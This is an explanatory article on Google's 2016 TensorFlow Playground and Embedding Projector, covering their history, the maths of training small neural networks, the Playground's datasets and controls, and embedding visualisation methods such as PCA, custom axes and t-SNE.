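# TensorFlow Playground and the Embedding Projector: Google's 2016 browser tools for exploring neural networks

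## Where the two tools came from and the ideas they rest on

TensorFlow Playground is a web page where anyone can build a very small neural network, train it and watch it change, without writing code. A neural network is a function built from layers of simple units, whose numerical weights a computer adjusts until the function fits a set of examples. The Embedding Projector is a web application for exploring embeddings, the long lists of numbers that represent words, images or other data inside a machine-learning model. Google released both tools in 2016, and both are associated with TensorFlow, its open-source library for machine learning. Daniel Smilkov, Fernanda Viégas and Martin Wattenberg were co-authors of the papers on both tools.

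The Playground came first. Its code repository, TensorFlow's *Deep playground* (2016), dates from 4 April 2016, and by 12 April a forum user had shared the working site in MetaFilter's *Digital Neurons in your Browser* (2016). *Direct-Manipulation Visualization of Deep Networks* (Smilkov, Carter and colleagues, 2017) is a short paper that describes the tool. Its text is dated 17 May 2016, about five weeks after the site was public, but it reached the preprint server arXiv only in August 2017. The Projector's paper came out before its code. *Embedding Projector* (Smilkov, Reif and colleagues, 2016) presented the tool in November 2016, and *Open sourcing the Embedding Projector* (Smilkov, 2016) announced the code release on 7 December, along with a standalone site for people who had not installed TensorFlow.

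The Playground paper has five authors, but the credits on the site, TensorFlow's *Tinker With a Neural Network Right Here in Your Browser*, name only Smilkov and Shan Carter as its creators. The credits also acknowledge D. Sculley for help with the original idea, and Viégas, Wattenberg and their teams for feedback and guidance. Carter appears to have worked at Google in 2016, although some press reports placed Carter at the New York Times. The paper gives a Google address for Carter, and the data-visualisation blog FlowingData wrote of Smilkov and Carter "at Google" on 25 April. In September, Olah and Carter (2016) both signed *Attention and Augmented Recurrent Neural Networks* as members of Google Brain, the company's deep-learning research team. Five of the Projector paper's six authors also worked at Google Brain, and the sixth, Emily Reif, was at Brown University. Carter is not among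 the six, but they thank Carter for "invaluable design contributions".

Both tools came from the Big Picture group, a small visualisation team at Google. Viégas and Wattenberg already led Google's data visualisation group in Cambridge, Massachusetts, when Johnson (2012) reported on one of their talks in *Big Pictures with Big Messages*. On Google's *Big Picture Group* page, the team said it aimed to make complex data "accessible, useful, and even fun", and listed the two tools beside a live map of denial-of-service attacks and a timeline of musical genres. The group later became part of People + AI Research (PAIR), an initiative that Viégas and Wattenberg founded at Google in 2017.

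### Units, layers and training

A unit, which the Playground's page calls a "neuron", does one small calculation. It multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results, adds a further number called the bias, and passes the total through an activation function $f$:

$$a = f(w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + \dots + w_nx_n + b)$$

A unit with weights 0.5 and −1 and a bias of 0.2 combines the inputs 0.6 and 0.1 into a total of 0.3 − 0.1 + 0.2 = 0.4. With ReLU as the activation function, which turns negative values into zero and leaves the rest unchanged, the output is 0.4. With tanh, which squeezes values to between −1 and 1, it is about 0.38.

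With two inputs, the points where the total equals zero form a straight line, and the unit can separate the points on one side from those on the other. Sato (2016), in *Understanding neural networks with TensorFlow Playground*, a beginner's guide from Google's cloud division, explained that changing the weights turns the line and changing the bias moves it. The same arithmetic works with more inputs. A greyscale image of 28 by 28 pixels supplies 784, and the line becomes a flat boundary in a space of 784 dimensions. Sato reported that a single unit can tell handwritten 8s from other digits with 90% accuracy, but a program that always answered "not 8" would score about as well, because only about one digit in ten is an 8. Sato's more meaningful figure is that ten such units, one per digit, can name the digit correctly 92% of the time.

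One line cannot separate a cluster of points from a ring of points around it. A network needs a hidden layer to do this, which is a row of units between the inputs and the output. In Sato's example, the hidden layer has three units, and each draws one line. The first splits left from right, the second picks out the top right, and the third picks out the bottom right. The output unit combines the three results into a closed region. Further layers can build more complicated shapes out of simpler ones. A weighted sum of weighted sums is still a weighted sum, so without a non-linear activation function between layers, a network of any depth could only draw a straight line.

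Nobody sets the weights by hand. They begin at random values, and training changes them in small steps so as to lower the loss, a number that measures how far the network's outputs are from the correct answers. Sato described the computer as nudging each parameter up or down to see whether the error shrinks. Training software normally reaches the same end by calculus. It works out how steeply the loss $L$ rises or falls with each weight and moves the weight downhill:

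$$w \leftarrow w - \eta \frac{\partial L}{\partial w}$$

The learning rate $\eta$ sets the size of the step. Suppose the tanh unit above should output 1, the loss is half the squared error, and the learning rate is 0.1. One step raises the first weight from 0.5 to about 0.53, the second from −1 to about −0.99, and the bias from 0.2 to about 0.25. The output for the same inputs rises from 0.38 to 0.44, closer to 1. Training repeats this many times over all the examples.

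A network with enough units can fit its examples almost perfectly and still do badly on new ones, because it has fitted chance details of the sample along with the pattern. Practitioners therefore train on one part of the data, the training data, and measure the loss separately on the rest, the test data, which has no influence on the weights. The Playground displays both losses. If the training loss keeps falling while the test loss levels off or climbs, the network is fitting noise.

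The learning rate is a hyperparameter, a setting that a person chooses before training starts. Others are the number of layers, the number of units in each, the activation function, and the strength of any regularisation (a penalty that discourages large weights). These choices interact, so a learning rate that suits a small network may be far too high for a larger one. Training does not by itself correct a bad choice.

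### Embeddings

Smilkov and colleagues define an embedding in the Projector paper as "a map from input data to points in Euclidean space", which is ordinary space with the ordinary notion of distance, except that it may have hundreds of dimensions. In their example, an engineer at a music service trains a model that assigns every song a point, and the service recommends songs whose points lie close to those of songs a listener already likes. The engineer can check the model by looking up the nearest neighbours of "Stairway to Heaven", which should include "Whole Lotta Love", another Led Zeppelin song, but not "Let It Go" from the film *Frozen*.

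The individual coordinates of an embedding have no meanings assigned in advance, and usually they don't stand for anything a person could name. In a conventional data table, by contrast, one column might hold a patient's age and another the activity of a particular gene. An embedding holds information in the distances between points and sometimes in directions. "Embedding Projector: Interactive Visualization and Interpretation of Embeddings" cites a well-known case in which researchers subtracted the point for "man" from the point for "woman" and got a direction that roughly meant "female".

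### What each tool was for

Smilkov and colleagues, who built the Playground, saw two obstacles for newcomers to deep learning, which is machine learning with many-layered networks. The first was that it is hard to picture from the equations what a network does to space. The second was that theory gave no clear answer to many practical questions. Choosing the number of layers or the activation function was a matter of "intuition and experience as much as theory", and people acquired that intuition slowly, by coding and training many different systems. An interactive visualization might help them learn faster, whether they could not program or were programmers who wanted to try many variations quickly. Smilkov and colleagues based both the choice of settings and their account of what learners find difficult on their experience teaching software engineers to use neural networks. They cite no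 survey or measurement of those difficulties.

The Projector was for people who already had a model and wanted to know what it had learned. To draw an embedding, they had to reduce its hundreds of dimensions to two or three. Plenty of software did that, but most of it produced a fixed picture, which shows only one of many possible views. After a first look, users typically want to switch views, zoom in, filter, and read the details of single points. Visualisation researchers had already built interactive systems for high-dimensional data, but these often assumed that each dimension had a meaning, which isn't true of embeddings. The Projector's developers knew of no existing tool that helped users find meaningful directions in an embedding. They based their account of users' needs on informal interviews with engineers and researchers inside Google and on the use of existing internal tools,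 so it reflects one company's habits.

### Predecessors

The closest forerunner of the Playground was ConvNetJS, a JavaScript library that Andrej Karpathy wrote as a PhD student at Stanford. Until then, training a network had generally meant installing software first. Karpathy advertised his library with the line "Open a tab and you're training." One of its demonstrations, which looks much like the Playground, trains a small network to separate red points from green ones on a plane. It trains on the points every tenth of a second and shows the network's current predictions as colors underneath them. A second panel shows how a chosen layer distorts the plane, displaying two of the layer's units at a time. To change the network, however, a visitor has to edit the code in a text box and press a button to reload it.

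The Playground kept the browser, the coloured plane and the live training. It replaced the text box with buttons and menus, and drew the response of every unit at once. Smilkov and Carter wrote their own small library for the calculations. They did not use TensorFlow because everything had to run in the browser, and they did not use ConvNetJS either, although the site resembled it enough that a commenter in the MetaFilter thread thought they had.

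In a series of illustrated essays on a personal blog, Chris Olah explained a neural network as something that stretches and folds space until a simple boundary can separate the data. The Playground paper credits these essays with letting a viewer watch a simple classifier train and see from several angles how it "learns a transformation of space". Olah also had aims beyond teaching, and the essay *Visualizing Representations* (2015) treats techniques for drawing high-dimensional data as building blocks for understanding the internal operations of deep networks. This is close to the Projector's purpose, but the Projector paper does not cite Olah, so the link is only one of shared subject matter.

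The Playground took its style of interface from direct manipulation, an idea from the computer scientist Ben Shneiderman, rather than from Karpathy's demonstrations or Olah's essays. "Direct-Manipulation Visualization of Deep Networks", the paper on the Playground, quotes a definition in which a user's changes should be "rapid, incremental and reversible". Rapid changes let someone learning about hyperparameters connect a cause with its effect, and incremental ones show how much effect a small adjustment has. Because changes are reversible, a bad guess does no harm, an idea that became the site's slogan: "You can't break it. We promise." "Embedding Projector: Interactive Visualization and Interpretation of Embeddings" also cites Shneiderman's work. Among earlier toolkits for exploring high-dimensional data, it includes a 1994 system by Christopher Ahlberg and Shneiderman in which users filtered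 a field of points and saw the display respond.

The last predecessor was Viégas and Wattenberg's own earlier work. The two had led the Visual Communication Lab at IBM. On 23 January 2007, with Frank van Ham, Jesse Kriss and Matt McKeon, they launched Many Eyes, a public website where anyone could upload data, turn it into an interactive chart and discuss the result. In *Many Eyes*, Viégas, Wattenberg and colleagues (2007) observed that their field usually took "scaling" to mean handling more data, and asked what would happen if the audience grew instead. Many visitors would arrive from a link with no training and leave at once if the page confused them, so the site had to make sense immediately. The Playground had the same constraint because strangers reached it through forums and blogs.

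Both 2016 papers cite Many Eyes for a narrower idea, sharing the exact state of a visualisation. An interactive chart can have hundreds of states, and two people cannot discuss what one of them sees unless the other can get to the same view. Many Eyes gave each saved view its own web address and let users attach a snapshot of the current view to a comment. Viégas and colleagues acknowledged that the technique was already common; their contribution was to use it on the open web. The Playground stores its settings in the page's address, so a teacher can prepare a configuration and send it to a class as a link. The Projector saves its state, including the computed positions of the points, in a small file that colleagues can open and step through.

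*Embedding Projector: Interactive Visualization and Interpretation of Embeddings* says that earlier work "has shown the benefits" of sharing saved views, but the Many Eyes figures don't fully support that claim. In its first two months, the site had about 100,000 user sessions and 1,463 registered users, who created some 1,700 visualisations but left only about 450 comments, or one for every 220 sessions. These figures show that members of the public would make charts if given the tools, but they don't isolate the effect of saved views. Better support for including the feature in the Projector is the paper's report that users were asking early in development to share particular views of their data.

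## How TensorFlow Playground trains and draws a network

The Playground opens with a square filled with orange and blue points beside an untrained network with two hidden layers, of four and two units. The network has to predict each point's colour from its position. Pressing play starts training, and the picture changes as the weights change. The site's own small library, not TensorFlow, does the calculations.

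### The data and the network

Google's *dataset.ts* (2016) contains formulas for six synthetic datasets. Four are for classification, where the network predicts which of two classes a point belongs to, and two are for regression, where it predicts a number. Coordinates reach about ±5 in most of the classification sets and ±6 in the regression sets. Lecture slides from the University of Maryland, Baltimore County, also list six datasets, with coordinates between −5 and 5. Smilkov and colleagues mention only four, with coordinates between −1 and 1. That range may have come from the classification labels, which are −1 or 1.

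| Dataset | Where the points lie | Correct answer (label) |
|---|---|---|
| Circle | Half within 2.5 of the centre, half between 3.5 and 5 from it | 1 inside, −1 outside |
| Exclusive or (XOR) | All over the square, but at least 0.3 from each axis | 1 if both coordinates have the same sign, otherwise −1 |
| Gaussian | Two round clusters, centred on (2, 2) and (−2, −2) | 1 for the first cluster, −1 for the second |
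| Spiral | Two arms that each wind 1.75 times around the centre | 1 on one arm, −1 on the other |
| Plane (regression) | All over the square | The sum of the coordinates divided by 10 |
| Multi gaussian (regression) | All over the square | Three peaks and three dips, each fading to 0 at a distance of 2 |

A slider adds noise in a way that depends on the dataset. It scatters the points of the spiral and widens the Gaussian clusters. In the circle and XOR sets, the points stay where they are, but some near the boundary get the wrong label because the generator computes each label from a randomly shifted copy of the point. At the highest setting, the shift can reach 2.5 along each axis. No network can predict randomly flipped labels, so the lowest achievable test loss on noisy data is well above zero.

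The visitor also chooses the network's inputs from the two coordinates $x_1$ and $x_2$, their squares, their product, and the sine of each coordinate. The squares, product and sines can make a hidden layer unnecessary. For the circle data, a single unit that receives the two squares, with weights of −1 and a bias of 9, computes $9 - x_1^2 - x_2^2$. This is zero on a circle of radius 3, which runs through the gap between the classes. Smilkov and colleagues included such features so that a teacher could show a linear classifier solving a non-linear problem.

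The function `buildNetwork()` assembles the network, connecting every unit to every unit in the previous layer. With two inputs, the default network therefore has 18 weights and 7 biases. The output unit gets its own activation function, which for classification is tanh, so predictions fall between −1 and 1. Every bias starts at 0.1 and every weight at a random value between −0.5 and 0.5.

### One training step

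Mohit Burkule's modified copy of the TensorFlow page prints the current network as code, which makes it possible to follow a single point through an untrained network of the default shape. Take the point (1, 1), which belongs to the inner class of the circle data and should get the answer 1. One of the four units in the first hidden layer has weights of −0.053 and 0.42, so its output is

$$\tanh(0.10 - 0.053 \times 1 + 0.42 \times 1) = \tanh(0.467) \approx 0.436$$

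The other three units do the same with their own weights. The two units in the second layer combine the four results into 0.302 and −0.079, and the output unit turns those into a prediction:

$$\tanh(0.10 + 0.053 \times 0.302 + 0.40 \times (-0.079)) \approx 0.084$$

The loss for a point is half the squared difference between prediction and label, which is about 0.42 here. Burkule's page shows an average loss of 0.516 on the training data and 0.510 on the test data. An average near 0.5 is to be expected before training, because a network that outputs roughly 0 everywhere is off by about 1 on every point, and half of 1² is 0.5.

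Backpropagation then works out how much each weight contributed to the error, starting at the output and moving back. The library multiplies the output's error by the slope of the activation function at that point. For tanh, the slope is one minus the square of the output, as shown in the code quoted in *神经网络游戏场05*, a Chinese blog post about the library. The product here is (0.084 − 1) × 0.993, or about −0.909. Multiplying this by the value that came in along a connection gives the derivative of the loss with respect to that connection's weight.

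If this point were the only one in its batch, the default learning rate of 0.03 would raise the output unit's bias from 0.1 to about 0.127 and the weight of 0.053 to about 0.061. The weight of 0.40 would fall very slightly. The library also passes the error signal back through the original weights. The unit with the weight of 0.40 receives −0.364 and the unit with the weight of 0.053 receives −0.048, so the unit with more influence on the answer gets more of the correction. The library then repeats the calculation at both units for the layer before them.

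The library averages the derivatives over a batch of points, ten by default, before updating the network. According to the UMBC slides, each dataset has 500 points. Half of them are used for training by default, so one pass through the training data, called an epoch, consists of 25 updates. The page then recalculates both losses and redraws the network.

### Reading the picture

The layout is a standard network diagram, with inputs on the left, hidden layers in the middle and the output on the right. The lines between units are thicker for weights of larger magnitude, and are blue for positive weights and orange for negative ones. Above the output, a graph plots the training loss and the test loss over time.

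The box for each unit contains a heatmap, a small coloured square that shows the unit's output for every possible position of a point. Smilkov and colleagues call this the "new twist" in their design. Karpathy's demonstration showed only two units at a time. Playground shows every heatmap at once, so a viewer can see the half-planes in the first layer and follow the lines to see which of them the next layer has combined into a corner or a closed region. Hovering over a unit enlarges its heatmap over the output square, where the viewer can compare it with the data points.

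Playground can draw each unit's output as a heatmap because the data has only two coordinates. A unit in any layer depends only on $x_1$ and $x_2$, so a flat square can show its output for every combination of the two. This also holds when the visitor adds squares or sines, since the page computes them from the same coordinates. The heatmap doesn't show how much a unit matters, so a unit whose heatmap looks perfect may have almost no effect on the answer if the lines leaving it are thin.

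The code for Smilkov and Carter's *A Neural Network Playground* defines one colour scale for data, units and weights, running from orange for negative values through pale grey to blue for positive ones. Pale areas in the output square mark where the network's prediction is close to zero. TensorFlow's notes on the site give the same general rule, but a later sentence about the data points lists the two colours in the opposite order, and the UMBC slides repeat the reversal.

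### Controls and saved settings

Smilkov and colleagues chose the controls to match decisions that engineers make in real projects. Most are menus or sliders with a fixed set of values:

| Setting | Choices | Default |
|---|---|---|
| Learning rate | Eleven values from 0.00001 to 10 | 0.03 |
| Activation function | ReLU, tanh, sigmoid (values squeezed between 0 and 1), linear (sum left unchanged) | tanh |
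| Regularisation | None, L1 (penalty on the size of weights), L2 (penalty on their squares) | None |
| Regularisation rate | Ten values from 0 to 10 | 0 |
| Share of data used for training | 10% to 90% | 50% |
| Noise | 0 to 50 | 0 |
| Batch size | 1 to 30 | 10 |

Buttons add or remove layers and units. Other buttons run the training continuously, advance it one step, or reset the network to new random weights. One checkbox shows the test points over the output, and another reduces the output to two flat colours, which shows the predicted class but hides how close each prediction is to zero. Visitors can also click a connection or a bias and type in a value, so they can build a network by hand and see its output without training it.

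In Google's *state.ts* (2016), the page's web address stores the dataset, the chosen features, the shape of the network, the hyperparameters and a random seed, a number that lets another browser generate the same "random" data. It does not store the weights, so someone who opens a shared link gets the same experiment but has to run the training again, and any weights a teacher has set by hand are lost.

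The address also records which controls to hide. A teacher preparing a lesson on learning rates can hide the other menus and give students a link to a page where they can change only the learning rate. Smilkov and colleagues used series of such links to build step-by-step tutorials, which they called "living lessons".

### How many units does XOR need?

In the XOR data, the top-right and bottom-left quadrants belong to one class and the other two quadrants to the other. No single straight line can separate them. Three ReLU units in one hidden layer can, with the output unit adding up their results as follows:

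$$f(x_1, x_2) = \text{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2) - \text{ReLU}(x_1) - \text{ReLU}(x_2) + 0.2$$

At (2, 3) the sum is 5 − 2 − 3 + 0.2 = 0.2. At (−2, −3) all three units output zero, so the sum is again 0.2. At (2, −3) the sum is 0 − 2 − 0 + 0.2 = −1.8, and at (−2, 3) it is 1 − 0 − 3 + 0.2 = −1.8. The sign is right in all four cases. In general, the first three terms cancel when the coordinates have the same sign. When the signs differ, they add up to minus the smaller of the point's distances to the two axes. The formula therefore gives the wrong sign only when the coordinates have different signs and the point is within 0.2 of an axis. The Playground's data generator keeps all points at least 0.3 from the axes, so without noise this network classifies every point correctly.

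It would still have a high loss. The tanh in the output unit turns the 0.2 into a prediction of about 0.2, and because the label is 1, the loss is 0.32. Multiplying the output unit's weights and bias by ten doesn't move the boundary, but it raises the prediction to 0.96 and reduces the loss on those points to below 0.001. This is one reason the lines can keep thickening after the coloured regions have stopped moving.

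Google set the same problem as an exercise in its Machine Learning Crash Course, with written answers. A single linear unit fails. Two ReLU units do better but "cannot reflect all the nonlinearities" in the data. Two units are enough for the textbook version of XOR because it has only four points, one in each corner, which they can separate by marking off a diagonal band. In the Playground, points fill the quadrants. By simple geometry, even the best-placed symmetrical diagonal band would misclassify about 13% of the noise-free points.

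Three units are enough, and Google's description of a successful run matches the formula above: one heatmap has a nearly vertical edge, one a nearly horizontal edge and one a diagonal. Many runs fail because two of the units learn the same line, which in effect leaves the network with only two units. The viewer can see the duplicate heatmaps. Adding more units to the layer makes success more likely, because the network can then still have three distinct units when two learn the same line.

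Adding layers helps less. A second hidden layer can improve on two first-layer units by combining their lines into a shape such as a quadrant, but Google suggests that widening the first layer may make more sense. If the first layer has only one unit, more layers will not help. For example, a unit that computes $x_1 + x_2$ gives the same result for (3, −2) and (0.5, 0.5), which belong to different classes, and later layers cannot recover the difference.

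In a companion exercise on random starting weights, students train the same network on the XOR data four or five times, for at least 500 steps each, resetting it between runs. In Google's answer, the final shape was different on each run, and the highest test loss was almost twice the lowest. With another layer and a couple of extra units, the runs looked roughly alike. Four or five runs are enough to show that the starting weights matter, but too few to estimate how often a network of a given size succeeds. Google gives no success rates for the three-unit network.

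### What failure looks like

Smilkov and colleagues considered badly chosen settings just as instructive as good ones. In one of their examples, the network is larger than the problem requires. The heatmaps show that several units in the first hidden layer already come close to solving the task. Many of the other units hardly affect the result. A user could not tell this from the loss curve alone, because the loss is low whether or not the network is too large.

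In another of the paper's examples, the learning rate was set to its maximum, and the network still completely failed to classify the data after many epochs. The picture had thick lines and harsh, high-contrast heatmaps. The training step above shows how this can happen. With a learning rate of 10 instead of 0.03, that correction would have raised the output unit's bias from 0.1 to about 9.2. The two units feeding it can only output values between −1 and 1, and their connections are too weak to outweigh such a bias, so the network would output almost exactly 1 for every point on the plane. The slope of tanh is close to zero there, so later corrections would be tiny even for points with the wrong answer. The paper also describes failures that look quite different, in which the weights shrink towards zero and the heatmaps become no more complex from one layer to the next.

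The spiral is the hardest of the classification sets. Along a straight line out from the centre, the two arms alternate about every 1.4 units, so the network has to build a boundary that curls between them. Smilkov and colleagues saw onlookers "laugh and even gasp" as a network failed to separate the arms, and Reddit users competed to find settings that worked. In Google's exercise, students first look for the lowest test loss they can get from $x_1$ and $x_2$ alone, with any number of layers and units. They then add products and sines as inputs and check whether the boundary becomes smoother.

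### Which lessons carry over to large models

The Playground leaves out much of what practitioners use. It has no convolution, in which a network applies the same small set of weights across a whole image, and no attention, which language models use to weigh different parts of a text against each other. It also lacks dropout, which switches off random units during training to reduce overfitting. Smilkov and colleagues reported that users often asked for dropout, and they hoped that outside developers would extend the tool to convolutional and other kinds of networks. The default network has 25 adjustable numbers, while large language models have billions.

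Some of the Playground's lessons apply to networks of any size. Any network trained by gradient descent can overshoot if its steps are too big. The finding that spare units make training more reliable also fits the general practice of building networks larger than the task requires.

Google's warning about large networks applies less well outside the Playground. In its answers, Google explains that a network with too many units can draw an island around a single mislabelled point, and that it "often performs worse than the simpler model". Students can watch this happen in the Playground. In much larger networks, however, researchers have found that the test loss can fall again as the network grows past the size at which it fits its training data perfectly, a pattern known as double descent. The lesson that bigger networks generalise worse therefore holds in the Playground but is misleading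 about modern practice. Choosing features by hand is similar, since it helps a lot with the spiral but plays a much smaller part in models that learn from raw text or images.

Smilkov and colleagues argued that newcomers would build intuition faster with a tool in which each attempt takes seconds. They did not argue that settings found in the Playground would work elsewhere. This is a good argument for practice, but it assumes that intuition formed on two-dimensional data is mostly right about larger problems. The paper's evidence is the tool's success inside Google, a positive public reaction and the Reddit contest. This evidence shows that people enjoyed experimenting, but not whether someone who has mastered the spiral makes better choices on a real model.

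They also asked whether the same approach could serve researchers. New results often require more data and computing power than a browser can offer, but they thought it might be possible to build minimal "research playgrounds" that "yield insights and allow rapid experimentation". On this view, a small network is useful when it reproduces a behaviour of large networks in a form that someone can inspect completely and rerun at will. The XOR exercises already come close to this. How often a network of a given size finds a solution it can represent is a research question as well as a classroom one, and anyone can collect data on it in the Playground by repeatedly resetting and retraining the network.

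## How the Embedding Projector shows high-dimensional data

Before building the Projector, Smilkov and colleagues asked engineers and researchers at Google how they used embeddings or would like to use them. Three tasks came up repeatedly. Many people wanted to look at the nearest neighbours of a single point, because a word or song with sensible neighbours gave them reason to trust the model. Several wanted to see the overall shape of an embedding and find large clusters. People also wanted to find meaningful directions, such as the "female" direction among words. The developers built a neighbour list for the first task, general-purpose projections for the second and custom axes for the third.

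The points appear as a cloud in the middle of the screen. A panel on the left controls their colours and labels, and a panel on the right lets the user search for points and inspect them. The points come from a text file or from a TensorFlow checkpoint, which is a saved copy of a model's weights. Labels come from a separate file, and the program matches the two files by row order alone, according to *TensorBoard*, an older TensorFlow guide. If someone sorts only one of the files, the points get the wrong labels, but the picture still looks orderly.

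### PCA and custom axes

Users first see a three-dimensional view made by principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions in which the points spread out most. The first direction is the unit vector $v$ that maximises the variance of the points along it:

$$v_1 = \arg\max_{\|v\|=1} \frac{1}{n}\sum_i \big((x_i - \bar{x})\cdot v\big)^2$$

Here $\bar{x}$ is the average of all the points. The second direction has the greatest variance of any at right angles to the first, and so on. The Projector computes ten of these directions and lets the user choose two or three to draw. In a 2019 discussion copied in Lightrun's *Tensorboard Projector*, Smilkov explained that the program first reduces the data to 200 randomly chosen dimensions to save time, and that this can lose information. The site displays the warning "PCA is approximate".

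PCA ranks directions by variance, which need not have anything to do with meaning. The difference between formal and casual phrases might account for so little of the variance that it never shows up in the first ten components. With a custom axis, the user can look for it directly by typing in two searches. The program finds the points whose labels match each search, averages each group to get the centroids $c_1$ and $c_2$, and draws an axis from one to the other:

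$$u = \frac{c_2 - c_1}{\|c_2 - c_1\|}, \qquad \text{position of } x = x \cdot u$$

Suppose the centroids are (1, 1, 1) and (4, 5, 1). Their difference is (3, 4, 0), which has length 5, so the axis is (3, 4, 0)/5. The centroids fall at 1.4 and 6.4 on this axis, and the point (2, 3, 7) falls at (6 + 12)/5 = 3.6, a little less than halfway between them. Its third coordinate doesn't affect this position. In the full space, however, the point is more than 6 units from either centroid, while the centroids are only 5 units apart.

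Smilkov and colleagues tried custom axes on 35,000 common email phrases from Smart Reply, Google's system for suggesting short answers to emails. They found a "surprisingly regular relationship" between phrases ending in full stops and phrases ending in exclamation marks. When the code came out, Smilkov used the same data to show the 100 nearest neighbours of "See attachments." along an axis from "yeah" to "yes". The TensorFlow guide has a similar example, with the neighbours of "politics" on an axis from "worst" to "best". "Crisis", "violence" and "conflict" are on the left, and "ideas", "science" and "journalism" are on the right. The vertical axis in that picture is random, so a word's height has no meaning.

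In these examples, the two centroids would land at opposite ends of the axis even if the user searched for two random lists of words. The informative part is where the other points fall or, in the Smart Reply case, whether changing the punctuation moves many different phrases by a similar amount. Smilkov and colleagues gave no measurement of how regular the relationship was.

### t-SNE and UMAP

PCA and custom axes are both linear methods, so they show the data from a fixed angle, like a shadow. The third method in the original Projector, t-SNE (t-distributed stochastic neighbour embedding), is nonlinear. It arranges the points so that, as far as possible, each has the same neighbours on the screen as in the full space.

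Bergam, Snoeck and Verma (2025), in *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably*, set out the steps. The algorithm first turns the distances $d_{ij}$ from each point $x_i$ to the other points $x_j$ into probabilities:

$$p_{j|i} = \frac{e^{-d_{ij}^2/2\sigma_i^2}}{\sum_{k \neq i} e^{-d_{ik}^2/2\sigma_i^2}}$$

If a point has only three neighbors, at distances 1, 2 and 3, and $\sigma_i$ is 1, their probabilities are about 0.81, 0.18 and 0.01, so the closest one gets most of the weight. Raising $\sigma_i$ to 2 spreads the weight more evenly, to about 0.49, 0.33 and 0.18.

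The user sets $\sigma_i$ indirectly by choosing a perplexity, which is roughly the number of neighbours each point should take into account. Formally, perplexity is 2 raised to the entropy of the probabilities in bits. In the example, it is about 1.7 with the narrow setting and 2.8 with the wide one. The algorithm picks a separate $\sigma_i$ for each point to reach the chosen perplexity, so the setting is wider for points in sparse regions than for those in dense regions.

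It then averages the two directions, so that $p_{ij} = (p_{i|j} + p_{j|i})/2n$ for $n$ points, and computes matching probabilities for the drawn points $y_i$:

$$q_{ij} = \frac{(1 + \|y_i - y_j\|^2)^{-1}}{\sum_{k \neq l}(1 + \|y_k - y_l\|^2)^{-1}}$$

This function falls off more slowly than the first one, which gives moderately distant points more room on a crowded page. Finally, the algorithm moves the drawn points by gradient descent to reduce the mismatch between the two sets of probabilities:

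$$\text{KL}(P\,\|\,Q) = \sum_{i \neq j} p_{ij}\log\frac{p_{ij}}{q_{ij}}$$

Close neighbours drawn far apart have a large $p_{ij}$ and a small $q_{ij}$, and they add a lot to this sum. Pairs that are far apart in the data have a $p_{ij}$ near zero and contribute almost nothing, whether they are drawn 10 or 20 centimetres apart. This is why t-SNE is better at keeping neighbours together than at showing how far apart clusters are.

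The Projector runs t-SNE in the browser and animates every step. This is slow for large datasets, as *Realtime tSNE Visualizations with TensorFlow.js* (Pezzotti, 2018) also notes, so the site uses a sample of the points. It also uses a sample for UMAP, a newer method added after the Projector's release. UMAP links each point to its nearest neighbours, 15 by default in the standard software, and arranges the points so that linked ones attract and others repel. It usually keeps somewhat more of the overall layout than t-SNE but does not guarantee accurate distances.

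### Neighbours, subsets and saved views

Clicking on a point highlights its nearest neighbours in the cloud and lists them in the right-hand panel with their distances. TensorFlow labels the list "Nearest points in the original space", and Luus (2017), in *Interactive supervision with TensorBoard*, confirms that the early tool measured distance only in the high-dimensional input space, so the list did not repeat the picture's distortions. Luus, a researcher at IBM, contributed an option to measure distance in the PCA or t-SNE picture instead. TensorFlow's *Visualizing Data using the Embedding Projector in TensorBoard* describes neighbours as adjacent in the "low-dimensional" space, but this probably refers to the tutorial's own 16-dimensional embedding, which has few dimensions compared with the number of words in its vocabulary.

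The neighbour list uses the original space unless the user changes the setting, but its distances aren't always right. In the 2019 discussion, a user with 60 word vectors of 300 dimensions got cosine distances that did not match those from a standard library. Cosine distance is one minus the cosine of the angle between two vectors. Smilkov mentioned the reduction to 200 dimensions and advised switching off "Sphereize data", an option that shifts the points and scales every vector to length 1. Smilkov expected this option to change the distances but not the order of the neighbours.

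Moving the centroid to the origin can also change the order of a point's nearest neighbours. Take the points (1, 1), (4, 4) and (1, −2). The first two lie in the same direction from the origin, so their cosine distance is zero and (4, 4) is the nearest neighbour of (1, 1). Moving the centroid, (2, 1), to the origin turns the points into (−1, 0), (2, 3) and (−1, −3), and the third point is now nearest to the first. Another fault was that the neighbour search used a formula for cosine distance that works only if all vectors have length 1. A later code change, *Embedding Projector: fix knn for non-normalized vectors*, dealt with this. It is safer to compute distances separately when exact values are needed.

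The user can also select a group of points by clicking on one to get its neighbours, by searching, or by dragging out a sphere. "Isolate Points" then hides everything else and lets the user project the group alone. Because PCA finds the directions of greatest variation in the data it is run on, running it on one cluster can reveal differences that were too small to affect the projection of the whole dataset.

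Three-dimensional views are hard to read on a flat screen, so the Projector suggests depth by drawing nearer points larger, fading distant ones into fog and slowly rotating the cloud at the start. Labels and images always face the user. Saved views keep the computed positions, which is particularly useful with t-SNE because a colleague who reran the algorithm might get a different picture.

### What a picture can prove

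Before the Projector's release, two of its developers, Wattenberg and Viégas, published a warning about t-SNE plots with Ian Johnson. Their Distill article, *How to Use t-SNE Effectively* (2016), tests the algorithm on artificial data whose true structure is known. The Projector's t-SNE panel links to the article.

| Data | What t-SNE drew |
|---|---|
| Two clusters, one 10 times as spread out as the other | Two clusters of about the same size |
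| Three clusters of 50 points, with one gap 5 times as wide as another | Equal gaps at low perplexities, roughly correct gaps at 50 |
| Three similar clusters of 200 points | Misleading gaps at every perplexity tried |
| 500 random points in 100 dimensions | Distinct clumps at perplexity 2 |
| 75 points tightly packed inside a group of 75 that is 50 times as spread out | At perplexity 50, a ring around the inner group |

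The equal cluster sizes come from using a separate $\sigma_i$ for each point, which stretches dense regions and shrinks sparse ones. The gaps between clusters are harder to deal with, because a perplexity of 50 worked for the small clusters but failed for the larger ones, and users with real data have no correct answer to tune the setting against. Wattenberg and colleagues recommend trying several perplexities and running the algorithm until the points stop moving, which is easy to see in the Projector's animation.

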